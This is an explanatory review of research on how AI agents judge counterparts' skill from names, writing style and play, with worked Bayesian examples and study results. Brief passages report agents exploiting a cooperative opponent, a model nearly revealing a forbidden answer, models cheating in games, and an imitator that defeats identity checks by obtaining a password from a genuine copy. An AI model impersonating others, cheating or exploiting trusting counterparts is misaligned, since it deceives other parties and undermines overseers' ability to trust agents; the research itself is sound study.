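# How AI agents judge each other's capability and act on names and reputations

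## What an agent can know about its counterpart

An AI agent is a language model set up to act over several steps, often on behalf of a person or a firm. These agents now deal with each other as well as with people, haggling over goods, reviewing each other's code, voting in groups and dividing up work. In each case, an agent may judge how skilled its counterpart (the agent on the other side) is, and may act on that judgment. Researchers use game theory, survey methods and tests of the models' internal states to find out when this happens and whether it matters.

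In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let Claude agents buy and sell its employees' belongings in a small market. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a lab-grown ruby that came up for sale in parallel runs of the market. Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, opened at $60, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller one, opened at $40. A buying agent that read the $60 posting without knowing which model wrote it would have to decide whether the price was a sign of a tough seller and, if so, how to respond.

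### Labels, records and behaviour

The buyer could draw a capability estimate, a belief about the seller's skill, from three sources. One is a label, which is anything the buyer reads about who the seller is, such as a model name, a maker or a phrase like "very capable". Agents already exchange labels in a standard form through the Agent Cards of the A2A (agent-to-agent) protocol, in which an agent advertises its capabilities and provenance. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes these cards and points out that an agent makes these claims about itself, so somebody else would have to vouch for them.

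A record is information about past conduct, such as ratings, reviews or a history of moves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, a public and verifiable history of reliability, from trust, the private threshold that a delegator sets for a particular task. A well-regarded agent can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task. An agent can also inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk work.

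An agent can also observe its counterpart's early behaviour, such as its opening price, first few moves or first answer. This behaviour includes writing style, which can act as a kind of label because a model can sometimes tell who made another model from its prose.

The buyer may respond to its estimate of the seller with trust, relying on what the seller tells it. It may respond with targeting, singling out a counterpart to attack, eliminate or bargain hard with because of what it believes about that counterpart. Or it may respond with exploitation, using the seller's weakness or trust to gain at the seller's expense. The best response depends much more on the setting than on the estimate. Suppose an agent gets maths problems right 60% of the time and knows that its counterpart manages 80%. If they are partners, the agent does best to take the counterpart's answer where the two differ.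 If they are rivals in a game where players vote each other out, the 80% player is the most likely to win if it stays, so it is the natural one to remove. In bargaining, the buyer gains from finding out that the seller is weak, because a weak seller will probably give way under pressure. A reviewer short of time can spend less of it on a strong author's work, though how much less depends on how much harm a missed error would do. A finding that agents treat strong counterparts differently is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the payoffs.

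### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change an agent's estimate. Suppose that strong selling agents open with a hard offer 80% of the time and weak ones 40% (invented figures), and that the buyer can read the seller's openings on other items before it bargains for the ruby. The buyer starts at even odds that the seller is strong. A hard opening is twice as likely from a strong seller as from a weak one, so each one doubles the odds, to two to one (67%) after the first and four to one (80%) after the second. A soft opening comes from strong sellers 20% of the time and from weak ones 60%, so it cuts the odds to a third of what they were.

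If the seller has a famous name that justifies a starting chance of 90%, the odds start at nine to one. One soft opening lowers them to three to one, and a second lowers them to one to one, which offsets the name. A poor name takes more openings to offset in this example, because a hard opening is weaker evidence than a soft one. If the name sets the starting chance at 10%, the seller needs four hard openings to get past 50%.

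Whether the buyer should act differently depends on the stakes. Suppose the ruby is worth $75 to the buyer's owner and the seller asks $60, a price that either a weak or a strong seller might name. Paying it yields a gain of $15. The buyer could instead make a final offer of $40. A weak seller would accept, for a gain of $35, and a strong seller would refuse, for no gain. The lower offer is better on average as long as the chance of a strong seller is below 57%.

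| Openings seen | Chance of "strong", no label | Best move | Chance of "strong", famous name | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Press | 90% | Pay |
| One hard | 67% | Pay | 95% | Pay |
| Two hard | 80% | Pay | 97% | Pay |
| One soft | 25% | Press | 75% | Pay |
| Two soft | 10% | Press | 50% | Press |

The seller's name changes the buyer's best move in two of the five rows, where the buyer has seen nothing or only one soft opening. After two soft openings, the buyer should press a famous seller just as it would an unknown one. A name is useful early, when an agent has seen little of its counterpart's conduct, and should count for less as the agent sees more.

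The arithmetic assumes that each opening is fresh evidence about skill, which would have been risky to assume in Anthropic's market. Some owners told their agents to bargain hard, and the sellers among them had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews. Suppose three in ten owners order hard openings whichever model they have. One hard opening then raises even odds to only 60%, and two raise them to 64% rather than 80%, because an agent told to open hard will do so every time.

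An agent can learn something about a system's capability from its real name. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the name of an AI system and five sample questions from a benchmark (a standard test), and asked what share of the questions the system would get right. Claude ranked 81.7% of pairs of systems correctly, and a full description of each system raised that only to 82.0%. Their predictor moderates Claude's estimate and then counts it as four graded answers. If the moderated estimate is 80% and the system gets one of its first four questions right, the forecast is (1 + 4 × 0.8) / (4 + 4), or 52.5%. The estimate was about as accurate as four of the system's own answers on one set of cases and eight on another, although the figure of four is rough, with an interval from zero to ten. In simulation,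 the starting estimate made little difference after about seven answers.

Names are also less useful to a model for judging systems released after its training cutoff (the date at which its training text ends). GPT-4.1 beat a ranking by release date by 21 percentage points on systems older than its cutoff, but fell 4 points short of that ranking on newer ones. For systems released after Claude Opus 5.5's cutoff, published scores on other benchmarks gave the best ordering, ahead of names, with 83% of pairs correct. These results all concern test scores, and a name that predicts test scores well may be a poorer guide to how well a system negotiates.

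Agents do not necessarily revise their estimates as Bayes' rule requires. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers to read beliefs about an opponent from the internal states of three open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. In a repeated game, Llama 3.1 70B revised its belief by about the right amount early on but too little later. Across the models, agreement between internal beliefs and Bayes' rule had fallen below half its initial level by round ten. The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to recover from Llama's internal states than the moves in between. A seller that starts out tough but softens in the middle of a long negotiation might keep a reputation for toughness that it no longer deserves.

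*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das, Dube and colleagues, 2026) reports both exploitation and stubbornness in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. It had no label for the opponent, only the history of moves. Against an opponent that copied the model's previous move, the model increasingly concluded that the opponent always defected, and its confidence rose over the rounds whether or not it was right.

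### Four experimental designs

Experimenters can find out which source of information an agent is using by controlling what it sees. With no label, the agent has only the counterpart's conduct to go on. With a true label, it also sees the real name, and the difference between these two conditions measures what the name adds to what the agent had already worked out. With a false label, the experimenter changes the name but keeps the counterpart's model fixed, so the name no longer matches the behaviour. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) used all three conditions in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, shuffling the names of model families among the members of groups of nine to 25 agents. They then repeated the labelled conditions with colours in place of names, because a model name, unlike a colour, may carry a reputation.

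"No label" conditions can differ slightly in what they reveal about the counterpart. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) described the hidden counterpart as "another agent", which still reveals that it is not a person.

An experimenter can script a counterpart's history in advance and show the same record to every agent under test. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used scripted records alongside live games of repeated hide-and-seek. Because a scripted record is fixed, a model's forecast cannot change what it sees next, and all models face the same evidence. Live play lacks that control but is more realistic, because an agent has to learn from replies to its own moves. Das, Dube and colleagues used programmed opponents, which fall somewhere between the two. Each opponent follows a fixed rule, but under some rules its replies depend on what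 the model does.

### What a model name carries besides strength

A false label isolates the effect of the name, but not the effect of strength. "Claude" and "Qwen" differ in maker, family, typical style and fame, as well as in the skill a reader associates with them. If an agent bargains more gently with one than the other, any of these differences could be the cause.

Survey researchers have had this problem with human respondents. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that describing a country as "a democracy" also changes people's beliefs about where it is, so a difference in their support for attacking it may not be due to democracy. The comparison isolates the effect of democracy only if the label doesn't change any other relevant background beliefs. They recommend placebo tests, which ask respondents directly about a background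 feature to check that the label hasn't changed their beliefs about it.

The difficulty arises with agents in work by Choi and colleagues, where one model, the sender, explained maths problems to another, the solver. When the sender had the solver's name, weaker solvers improved by up to 10% and strong ones hardly changed, as expected if senders adapt their explanations to less able solvers. But the gains were also more noticeable when both models came from the same maker, such as when o4-mini explained to GPT-4o-mini, and the solver's strength does not explain that. The sender may have learned how models from its own maker behave, or the solver may simply find explanations from those models easier to follow.

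Much of what looks like knowledge of a rival's reputation could come from cues in its name, such as the word "mini". Shan and colleagues fitted a regression to parameter counts, version numbers, tier words such as "mini" or "pro", provider and release date. Without a language model, it ordered 74.4% of pairs correctly. Claude, given only the name, did 7 percentage points better.

Dafoe and colleagues also tested remedies. Asking respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help. Specifying background details helped with those details and closely related ones. Describing a scenario in which chance decides the attribute tended to reduce the imbalance on all background beliefs, though it raises other issues. For agents, an experimenter could hold the name constant and vary a stated test score, or tell the buyer that a coin flip gave this seller a strong or a weak model. Two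 of Anthropic's four runs did assign models by a fifty-fifty draw. Most studies so far have varied only the name, so their results are direct evidence about the effect of names and only indirect evidence about the effect of perceived strength.

### Belief, action and outcome

In the ruby example, a second hard opening raises the buyer's estimate from 67% to 80% but does not change its best move. An experimenter would detect the effect by asking the buyer for its opinion, but not by watching what it paid. Experiments therefore need to measure stated beliefs, actions and outcomes separately. In language models, these diverge more often than thresholds alone would explain.

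Sobotka and colleagues found that the beliefs they decoded from models' internal states were more accurate than the models' stated answers in four of five tests. The models also used these beliefs poorly. In about 95% of repeated matrix games, the best reply to the decoded belief would have scored higher than the model's actual play. Those models have between 20 and 70 billion parameters, and the gap between belief and action is probably narrower in frontier models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that choices follow beliefs only loosely in less capable models, while strong ones come closer to a threshold rule like the buyer's 57%. Xie and colleagues found something similar in GPT-5.4. When they replaced its estimate of what the opponent believed with the correct one, its agreement with the best available move rose from 66.7% to 96.3% over 54 decisions. GPT-5.4 could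 use an accurate belief but had more difficulty forming one from the history of play.

Even when an agent changes its actions because of what it believes about its counterpart, the change may not help it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten contract terms, and some received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The list described preferences rather than skill, but beliefs about either affect the outcome through the agent's actions. The informed agents recognised the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. Informed sellers then gave buyers more of what they wanted. On a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the ideal deal, informing only the seller lowered the seller's result from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719.

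Outcomes can also change without a change in belief. In the same negotiations, the first price offered predicted the final price far better than either side's actual preferences did. A seller that opens at $60 may well get more money from a buyer whose opinion of the seller hasn't changed.

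## Recognising a model from its writing and its skill from its play

Researchers have mostly used separate tests for what a model can learn from a counterpart's writing and what it can learn from its play. Since 2025, models have become much better at identifying a counterpart's developer from its prose. The evidence that they can judge its skill from its moves is weaker and harder to interpret.

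### Guessing the maker from a text

In June 2025, Choi and colleagues ran an early test of whether one model can recognise another from its text. One model, the identifier, read an answer by another model and picked its family from a list: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral or "cannot identify". Nine models from the five families took part. Maths solutions and code served as evidence of reasoning, news summaries and chat replies as evidence of style, and answers about elections and moral dilemmas as evidence of preferences. The researchers told the identifier in each prompt to consider only one kind of evidence.

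Identifiers did best with their own family, and many got over 90% of those texts right. But a model can score highly on its own family's texts by naming that family every time. Choi and colleagues therefore also reported F1, a measure that falls when an identifier gives a family's name to texts from other families. On maths solutions, GPT models had an F1 of 0.37 for recognising GPT. Two of the nine models were GPT models, so an identifier that answered "GPT" every time would have scored about 0.36. Claude models could tell families apart to some extent. In a test of whether the order of the options mattered, they scored 0.42 for Claude, 0.41 for GPT and 0.26 for Mistral, while GPT models scored 0.34 for GPT and almost zero for every other family.

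Identifiers were more accurate when their training data probably included text by or about the other model. They were right 33.8% of the time about models released before their own training cutoff and 14.9% of the time about later ones, which is worse than picking one of the five families at random. They recognised GPT mostly by its style and reasoning, and Claude more by its stated preferences. Choi and colleagues also let identifiers chat with the other model for up to three turns without asking who it was. Most identifiers improved as the conversation went on, but GPT and Claude models did not improve consistently.

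Those models are now well out of date. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) tested five newer models on a harder version of the task, with no list of options. The five read stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 companies and named the model that wrote each text.

| Model guessing | Right maker, all texts | Right maker, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right maker, texts from the other eight | Right exact model |
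|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The top three models almost always recognise a text from the three biggest makers. They largely agree that GPT hedges and points out gaps in the evidence, Claude has a dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini piles up adjectives and invents named sources in its news stories. General ability doesn't guarantee this skill. GPT-6.1 Sol is about as good as the top three at telling AI prose from human prose, but when asked which company's AI wrote a text, it mostly answers OpenAI or Anthropic.

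The figures for the big three also make a guess of "Claude" look more reliable than it is, because texts by other companies' models are mistaken for Claude's. The top three models attributed to Claude at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which come from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu. In a market with equal numbers of Claude and Kimi K3 sellers and no others, a buyer with these error rates would be right only about 53% of the time when it identified a seller as Claude.

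One explanation is distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's outputs and the new model picks up the other's style. Anthropic has reported that both companies did this with Claude. The timing fits for Moonshot, since Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% and 77% of texts by the two releases before Kimi K3. The models also cited the same dry wit in Kimi K3's and GLM-5.3's texts as in Claude's. For most other open-weight models that they mistook for Claude, they cited few of Claude's traits, so "Claude" was probably a default answer in those cases.

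### Cues that are easy to remove or fake

Much of the evidence of authorship is superficial. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes an earlier classifier trained to identify which of five chat systems wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time. Accuracy was still 88.9% with the words shuffled and 73.1% with formatting marks alone. A platform that stripped out formatting would remove some of this evidence but leave much of it.

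Code is harder for a model to attribute without training. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whether they had written a given solution to a programming problem. They averaged the accuracy on a model's own code with the accuracy on other models' code, so that a model couldn't do well by always giving the same answer. The averages were between 49% and 58%, and guessing would give 50%.

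When a model instead had to pick its own solution from a pair, its success depended on the solutions' relative length. Models whose code was usually longer scored 79–84%, and models whose code was usually shorter scored 29–41%, far below chance. They seem to have picked whichever solution was longer and better documented. Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and type hints and renamed variables, without changing how the programs worked. Ten of the twelve results they retested fell to chance. A trained classifier could still separate most pairs, so the code still contained clues to its author that the models weren't using.

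These were mostly small or older models, and the newest ones may do better. The samples were also short, averaging about seven lines for Grok 4 Fast and 18 for GPT-5. Haggling messages are short too, so for a buyer, reading one offer may be more like reading these samples than like reading a whole op-ed.

An agent may also disguise itself as another model. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model questions a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of itself or a different model imitating it. The imitator passes if the questioner identifies its partner correctly no more than half the time, plus a small margin. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 began to suspect that its partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was performing "Claude-ness", but still concluded that it was talking to Claude.

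Scores in this game ranked nine models consistently with standard benchmarks. Style therefore probably identifies a model least reliably when that model is strong and has a reason to hide its identity. A shared secret doesn't necessarily help either. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that an imitator that would otherwise always be caught can become undetectable if it is allowed to question a genuine copy beforehand. In their example, a model's copies recognise each other by a stored password, and the imitator can ask a copy for it.

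### What agents do with a name

In Choi and colleagues' study of maths collaboration, the solver saw only the sender's version of the problem. Weaker solvers did better when the sender knew their names, and senders wrote differently for different names. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a more detailed explanation for Mistral's small model than for GPT-4o-mini, and came close to giving away the answer, which it had been told not to do. When it didn't know the solver's name, it tended to write shorter explanations with fewer equations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, as its solvers did about equally well whether or not it knew their names.

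The senders used the solver's name as a clue to its ability, but they had been prompted to give an explanation suited to the solver's "capabilities and characteristics". It is less clear that a model would adjust to a partner's weakness without that instruction.

In the second experiment, a model answered each of 100 questions twice, once knowing which model would judge the answer and once knowing only that the judge was anonymous. The judge then chose between the two answers. For most pairs of answering model and judge, the answer written for a named judge won more than half the time. Models adapted best to Llama as a judge and worst to DeepSeek. When DeepSeek judged its own answers, the one written for a named judge won about 39 times in 100, a ratio of wins to other results of 0.63.

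With 100 questions, chance alone could easily produce a ratio between about 0.67 and 1.5, so the pattern across pairs is better evidence than any single ratio. The explanation is also uncertain, since models may have tailored their answers to the judge's preferences, such as o4-mini's preference for detail, or simply tried harder for a named judge than for an anonymous one. Giving some models the wrong judge's name would help separate these explanations. In a third experiment, knowing the target model's name made no clear overall difference to attempts to get it to break its safety rules.

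In all three experiments, the experimenters supplied the name. The results show what a model does with a name it has been given, and a model may be more cautious with a name it has only guessed.

### Playing well without understanding the opponent

Estimating skill or intentions from play is a different problem, because an agent can win without judging its opponent accurately. Suppose a hider in a game of hide-and-seek can go left or right, and goes left 90% of the time. A seeker that estimates this chance at 55% and one that estimates it at 90% will both look left, so they will win equally often, even though the first has badly misjudged the hider.

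Xie and colleagues built their version of this game to tell these cases apart. The seeker gains a point when the two choices are the same and loses one when they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. A match lasts 50 rounds. The opponents are programs. Some follow simple rules, such as repeating a move that has just won. Others learn how the model tends to play, and the most sophisticated one in the main tests assumes that the model is also learning about it.

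Because these opponents are programs, Xie and colleagues know the exact probability of each next move. For the learning opponents, they also know the opponent's belief, meaning its prediction of what the model will do. They can therefore score the model separately on the points it wins, its forecast of the opponent's next move and its report of the opponent's belief. They measure the last two by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one. The baseline is always answering 50%, which any useful forecast should beat.

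When GPT-5.4 knew the opponent's rules and had to track its internal state from round to round, its forecast was within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 decisions. Without the rules, it had to learn about the opponent from past moves, and its forecasts had an error of 0.064 over 24 new matches. When it was also asked to report the opponent's belief, the forecast error was 0.059, a difference that could easily be chance. Its belief reports had an error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have got by always answering 50%.

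The histories contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. A predictor trained on other matches of the same kind had a forecasting error of only 0.019 on the same histories, although that training gave it an advantage. In a separate set of matches, giving GPT-5.4 the correct belief cut its forecasting error from 0.043 to 0.015 and improved its choice of moves. Correct beliefs led to much better choices than the same beliefs in shuffled order, so the content of the belief mattered. Even so, GPT-5.4 may only have been applying a simple rule, such as hiding wherever the seeker doesn't expect it.

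The experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open-weight model, show that a model can learn to play better without learning to predict its opponent well. Xie and colleagues first fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples of good moves. Against the most sophisticated opponent it had trained on, its average result rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A second version, trained to write out a prediction before moving, also played better. Training reduced its forecasting error from 0.168 to 0.131, but always answering 50% would have given an error of 0.052.

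They then trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the opponent's probabilities and told it the opponent's type and settings. The forecasting error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. This description was a very informative label, and the model came to depend on it. On a new set of matches, removing the description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Leaving it out of half the training examples reduced the model's error when working from history alone, from 0.049 to 0.034. The model improved against the two more sophisticated kinds of learner but got worse against the simplest.

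### Reacting to an opponent's conduct

An agent that responds quickly to a change in its opponent may seem to have understood it. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) measured how quickly players adapted in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the opponent's strategy switched partway through. Their best model took 3.7 rounds on average to recover, and ten human players took 5.4. Singh and colleagues write in their introduction that models adapted more slowly than people, but report in their abstract and results that models adapted faster.

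A quick recovery is consistent with the poor forecasts in hide-and-seek, because an agent can notice that cooperation has stopped working without knowing what its opponent will do next. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, responds to a switch within one round and has no model of the opponent. An agent can also adapt well to an opponent without learning anything that would help it judge the same opponent in another game.

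An opponent's moves don't always reveal its strategy. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to recognise four standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and always cooperating, and applied the best classifier to ten-round games between models. But if both players cooperate throughout, tit-for-tat produces the same moves as always cooperating. An agent would have to defect, and perhaps spoil the cooperation, to find out which strategy it faced. With an accurate label, it could know without defecting.

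Models are also inconsistent in what they infer from the same evidence. In a small poker game, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found that a model's estimates of an opponent's next move could range from 10% to 90% in the same situation. Their remedy is to give the model a running estimate of the opponent's style, which combines the whole record with recent play:

estimate = α × (estimate from all past play) + (1 − α) × (estimate from recent play)

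The weight α is between 0 and 1. If an opponent has a 20% chance of being a bluffer based on the full record and an 80% chance based on recent play, and α is one half, the model receives an estimate of 50%. A higher α makes the estimate steadier but slower to reflect changes in the opponent's play. Adding opponent estimates to an otherwise plain model raised its average payoff from 0.78 to 0.93 in the poker game and from 1.44 to 2.05 in a card-bidding game. In a dice game, its payoff fell from 0.22 to 0.20.

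More detail about an opponent can change an agent's strategy without clearly improving its results. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a decision policy. Both had a broad profile of the opponent, such as "competitive–hardline". One also had a more detailed description of how the opponent operated, including how much it relied on planning or memory. Fixed rules produced the profiles, so the experiment doesn't test whether a language model could have worked them out.

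In simulation, the extra detail changed the chosen strategy in 10.5% of bargaining cases, 12.8% of negotiations and 63.9% of persuasion games. On a 100-point scale, the average score moved by −0.09 in bargaining, +0.23 in negotiation and about zero in persuasion, where strategy changed most often. In live bargaining games, the better informed version came out 2.5 percentile points ahead, but with only 17 games for one version and 21 for the other, the plausible range ran from 13 points behind to 19 ahead. The live results for negotiation and persuasion were also too uncertain to show a gain.

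### Knowing the maker is not knowing the skill

Every seller in Anthropic's market was a Claude model, so to identify the strong sellers by their writing style, a buyer had to tell Opus from Haiku, not just recognise Claude. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five models that Desai and colleagues tested, named the right product line, such as Claude Opus, for 41% of texts. It named the exact model for 64% of texts by the three oldest models, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. When it can't identify the exact model, it tends to name an older one from the same company, so a buyer that relied on this guess might well underestimate a new seller.

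Trained classifiers can also have trouble distinguishing models within a family. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports 82% accuracy in choosing among eight model families, where chance is 12.5%, but only 62% accuracy in distinguishing Llama-3.1-8B from another model in its family, where chance is 50%.

Size is a rough guide to strength, and models have done poorly at guessing that too. Choi and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to guess from four models' code which of four size bands each belonged to. It was right 15% of the time for Llama 3.1 and 25% for Mistral's small model, no better than chance. It scored 75% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Choi and colleagues list that model's size as unknown, so it is unclear what they marked the guesses against.

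Winnings can also mislead an agent about its counterpart's general ability, because a few rounds of one game test only a narrow part of what a model can do. Against the most sophisticated opponent in the main hide-and-seek tests, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points per match as seeker, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0. The smaller model also lost less as hider. An observer who ranked the two by these results would have put the smaller model first, though the larger one is better for most other purposes. The runs weren't closely matched, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

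How well early behaviour can replace a name therefore depends on what the agent wants the name for. If a model comes from one of the three largest makers, a page of its prose identifies the maker nearly as well as a label would, provided that no imitators or distilled models are present. The page is a poor substitute for the model's exact name, which carries far more information about strength. For predicting a particular opponent's next move, past play should eventually be more useful than any name, but GPT-5.4 got much less out of that history than a trained predictor did. A buyer that has read one posting offering a ruby for $60 might be able to guess that Claude wrote it, but would still have little idea whether the seller will accept $40.

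## When the prompt describes the opponent as human, weak or strong

An agent that can't judge a counterpart from its prose or its play may still be given a crude description of it, such as "human", "very weak" or "very capable". Studies conflict on whether such descriptions change what a model does. In a number-guessing game, most models gave very different answers when the prompt described the other players as AIs rather than humans. In games where models had a chance to cheat, most cheated about as often however the prompt described the opponent.

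### The guessing game

Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. But if the others have all worked that out, the average will be 33 and the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning gives 15, then 10, and so on towards 0. If everyone guesses 0, nobody can do better by switching, so 0 is the game's Nash equilibrium.

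But 0 is a bad guess when many other players are guessing 33. A player wants to be only one step ahead of the others, so a guess reveals what the player expects them to do. In a large group, someone who guesses 20 expects an average of about 30. A lower guess shows that the player thinks the others reason further ahead, as long as the player is thinking about them at all.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three prompts were identical except that the model played "against humans", "against other AI models" or "against AI models like you". The last wording comes close to telling a model that it faces copies of itself. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for 4,200 answers.

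Of the 28 models, 21 guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans, and no higher when the AIs were described as "like you". The typical model in this group had a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Twelve of the 21, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, dropped to 0 against AIs. The other nine, six of them Claude models, lowered their guesses but stayed above 0.

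| Model | Median guess against humans | Against other AIs | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 14.4 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the older and smaller models seem to take the same number of reasoning steps against every opponent: none for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one for Claude 3 Haiku and two for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which always guessed about 22. GPT-4.1 nano usually played the equilibrium regardless of its opponents.

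Kim concludes that the 21 models rank themselves as the most rational players, other AIs next and humans last. The evidence for putting humans last is strong, since the models' median guesses were 15.6 points lower on average against AIs than against humans. All 21 models show this drop, but only because Kim used the same comparison to select them. The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is a further drop of 1.15 points.

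The models' low estimate of human players' ability was reasonable, because people rarely guess near 0. Their estimate of other AIs' ability was slightly too high. If all 28 models had played each other, each making its median guess against other AIs, the average would have been 7.8 and the winning number 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with a guess of 5, and the models that guessed 0 would have lost.

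### Self-awareness or a learned belief

Kim calls the 21 models self-aware, meaning only that they adapt their strategy to the type of opponent, and makes no claim about consciousness. Kim argues that the ranking holds across many different models, and that the extra drop for "like you" suggests they have a model of themselves rather than reacting to surface wording.

A simpler explanation is that models have learned how deeply each kind of player tends to reason. Economists have written about this game for three decades, so models were probably trained on text reporting that people often guess in the 20s and 30s and that perfectly rational players guess 0. The explanation then only requires that models associate AIs with rational players.

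People make the same distinction, though they aren't reasoning about themselves when they do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play for money in groups of three. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share guessing 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Practice may explain some of the difference, since the students always played against people first. Without the one session in which the game against people was the students' first task, the gap shrank from 6 points to 4 and could have been chance. Di Cagno and Lin (2025), in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?*, also found that people overestimated rivals who had AI guidance and reasoned more deeply against them.

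The students misjudged their opponents, since both chatbots (2023 versions) had guessed 50. This didn't hurt their results, because any guess below 50 beats two players who both guess 50. A low guess also doesn't always mean that a student expected the chatbots to reason well. In their explanations, six of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the chatbots said the chatbots would reason their way to 0, but four expected them to cooperate and share the prize.

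Only the drop for "like you" requires a model to have any information about itself. Twelve of the 21 models already had a median guess of 0 against other AIs, so their medians could not fall. The median fell in all nine of the others, by 2.7 points on average. The effect is probably real, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the models rank themselves above their peers. "Other AI models" could include weak ones, which "AI models like you" rules out, so a model that rates itself as fairly capable would guess lower for that reason alone.

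Kim's classification also makes self-awareness look more closely tied to the results than it is. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a median guess of 16 against humans and 10 against other AIs, but Kim classifies it as not self-aware because its median for "like you" was 10.5. If Kim had asked only whether models guess lower against AIs than against humans, 23 of the 28 would have passed.

The exact wording of the prompts matters too. Kim's methods section gives the phrase "other AI models", but the results section describes the opponents as "advanced AI models". If "advanced" appeared in the prompts, the models were responding to a statement about capability as well as to the word "AI". Kim lists sensitivity to wording as a limitation.

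### Descriptions of skilled and unskilled people

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) found that models also distinguish between skilled and unskilled humans, as they should if they act on beliefs about reasoning. Five models played each of 16 versions of the game 50 times, against people whom the prompt described in different ways. In one pair of versions, the opponents had either high or low scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures how well people resist an intuitive but wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 8.5 on average against high scorers and 27.9 against low scorers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 0.4 and 24.9. GPT-4o mini showed the smallest difference, and the difference reversed slightly when the researchers rephrased the prompt with synonyms.

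These shifts are hard to interpret because the prompts described the model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that guesses 28 against low scorers may be playing the part of a low scorer rather than estimating what low scorers will do.

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do, because the models usually guessed lower than the people in the original experiments. Lower guesses don't necessarily mean that the models overestimated people, since the winning number is two-thirds of the human average and a model should therefore guess below that average. The table compares the models' average guesses with the winning number in three experiments with groups of about 18.

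| Human players | Their average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students from various faculties | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
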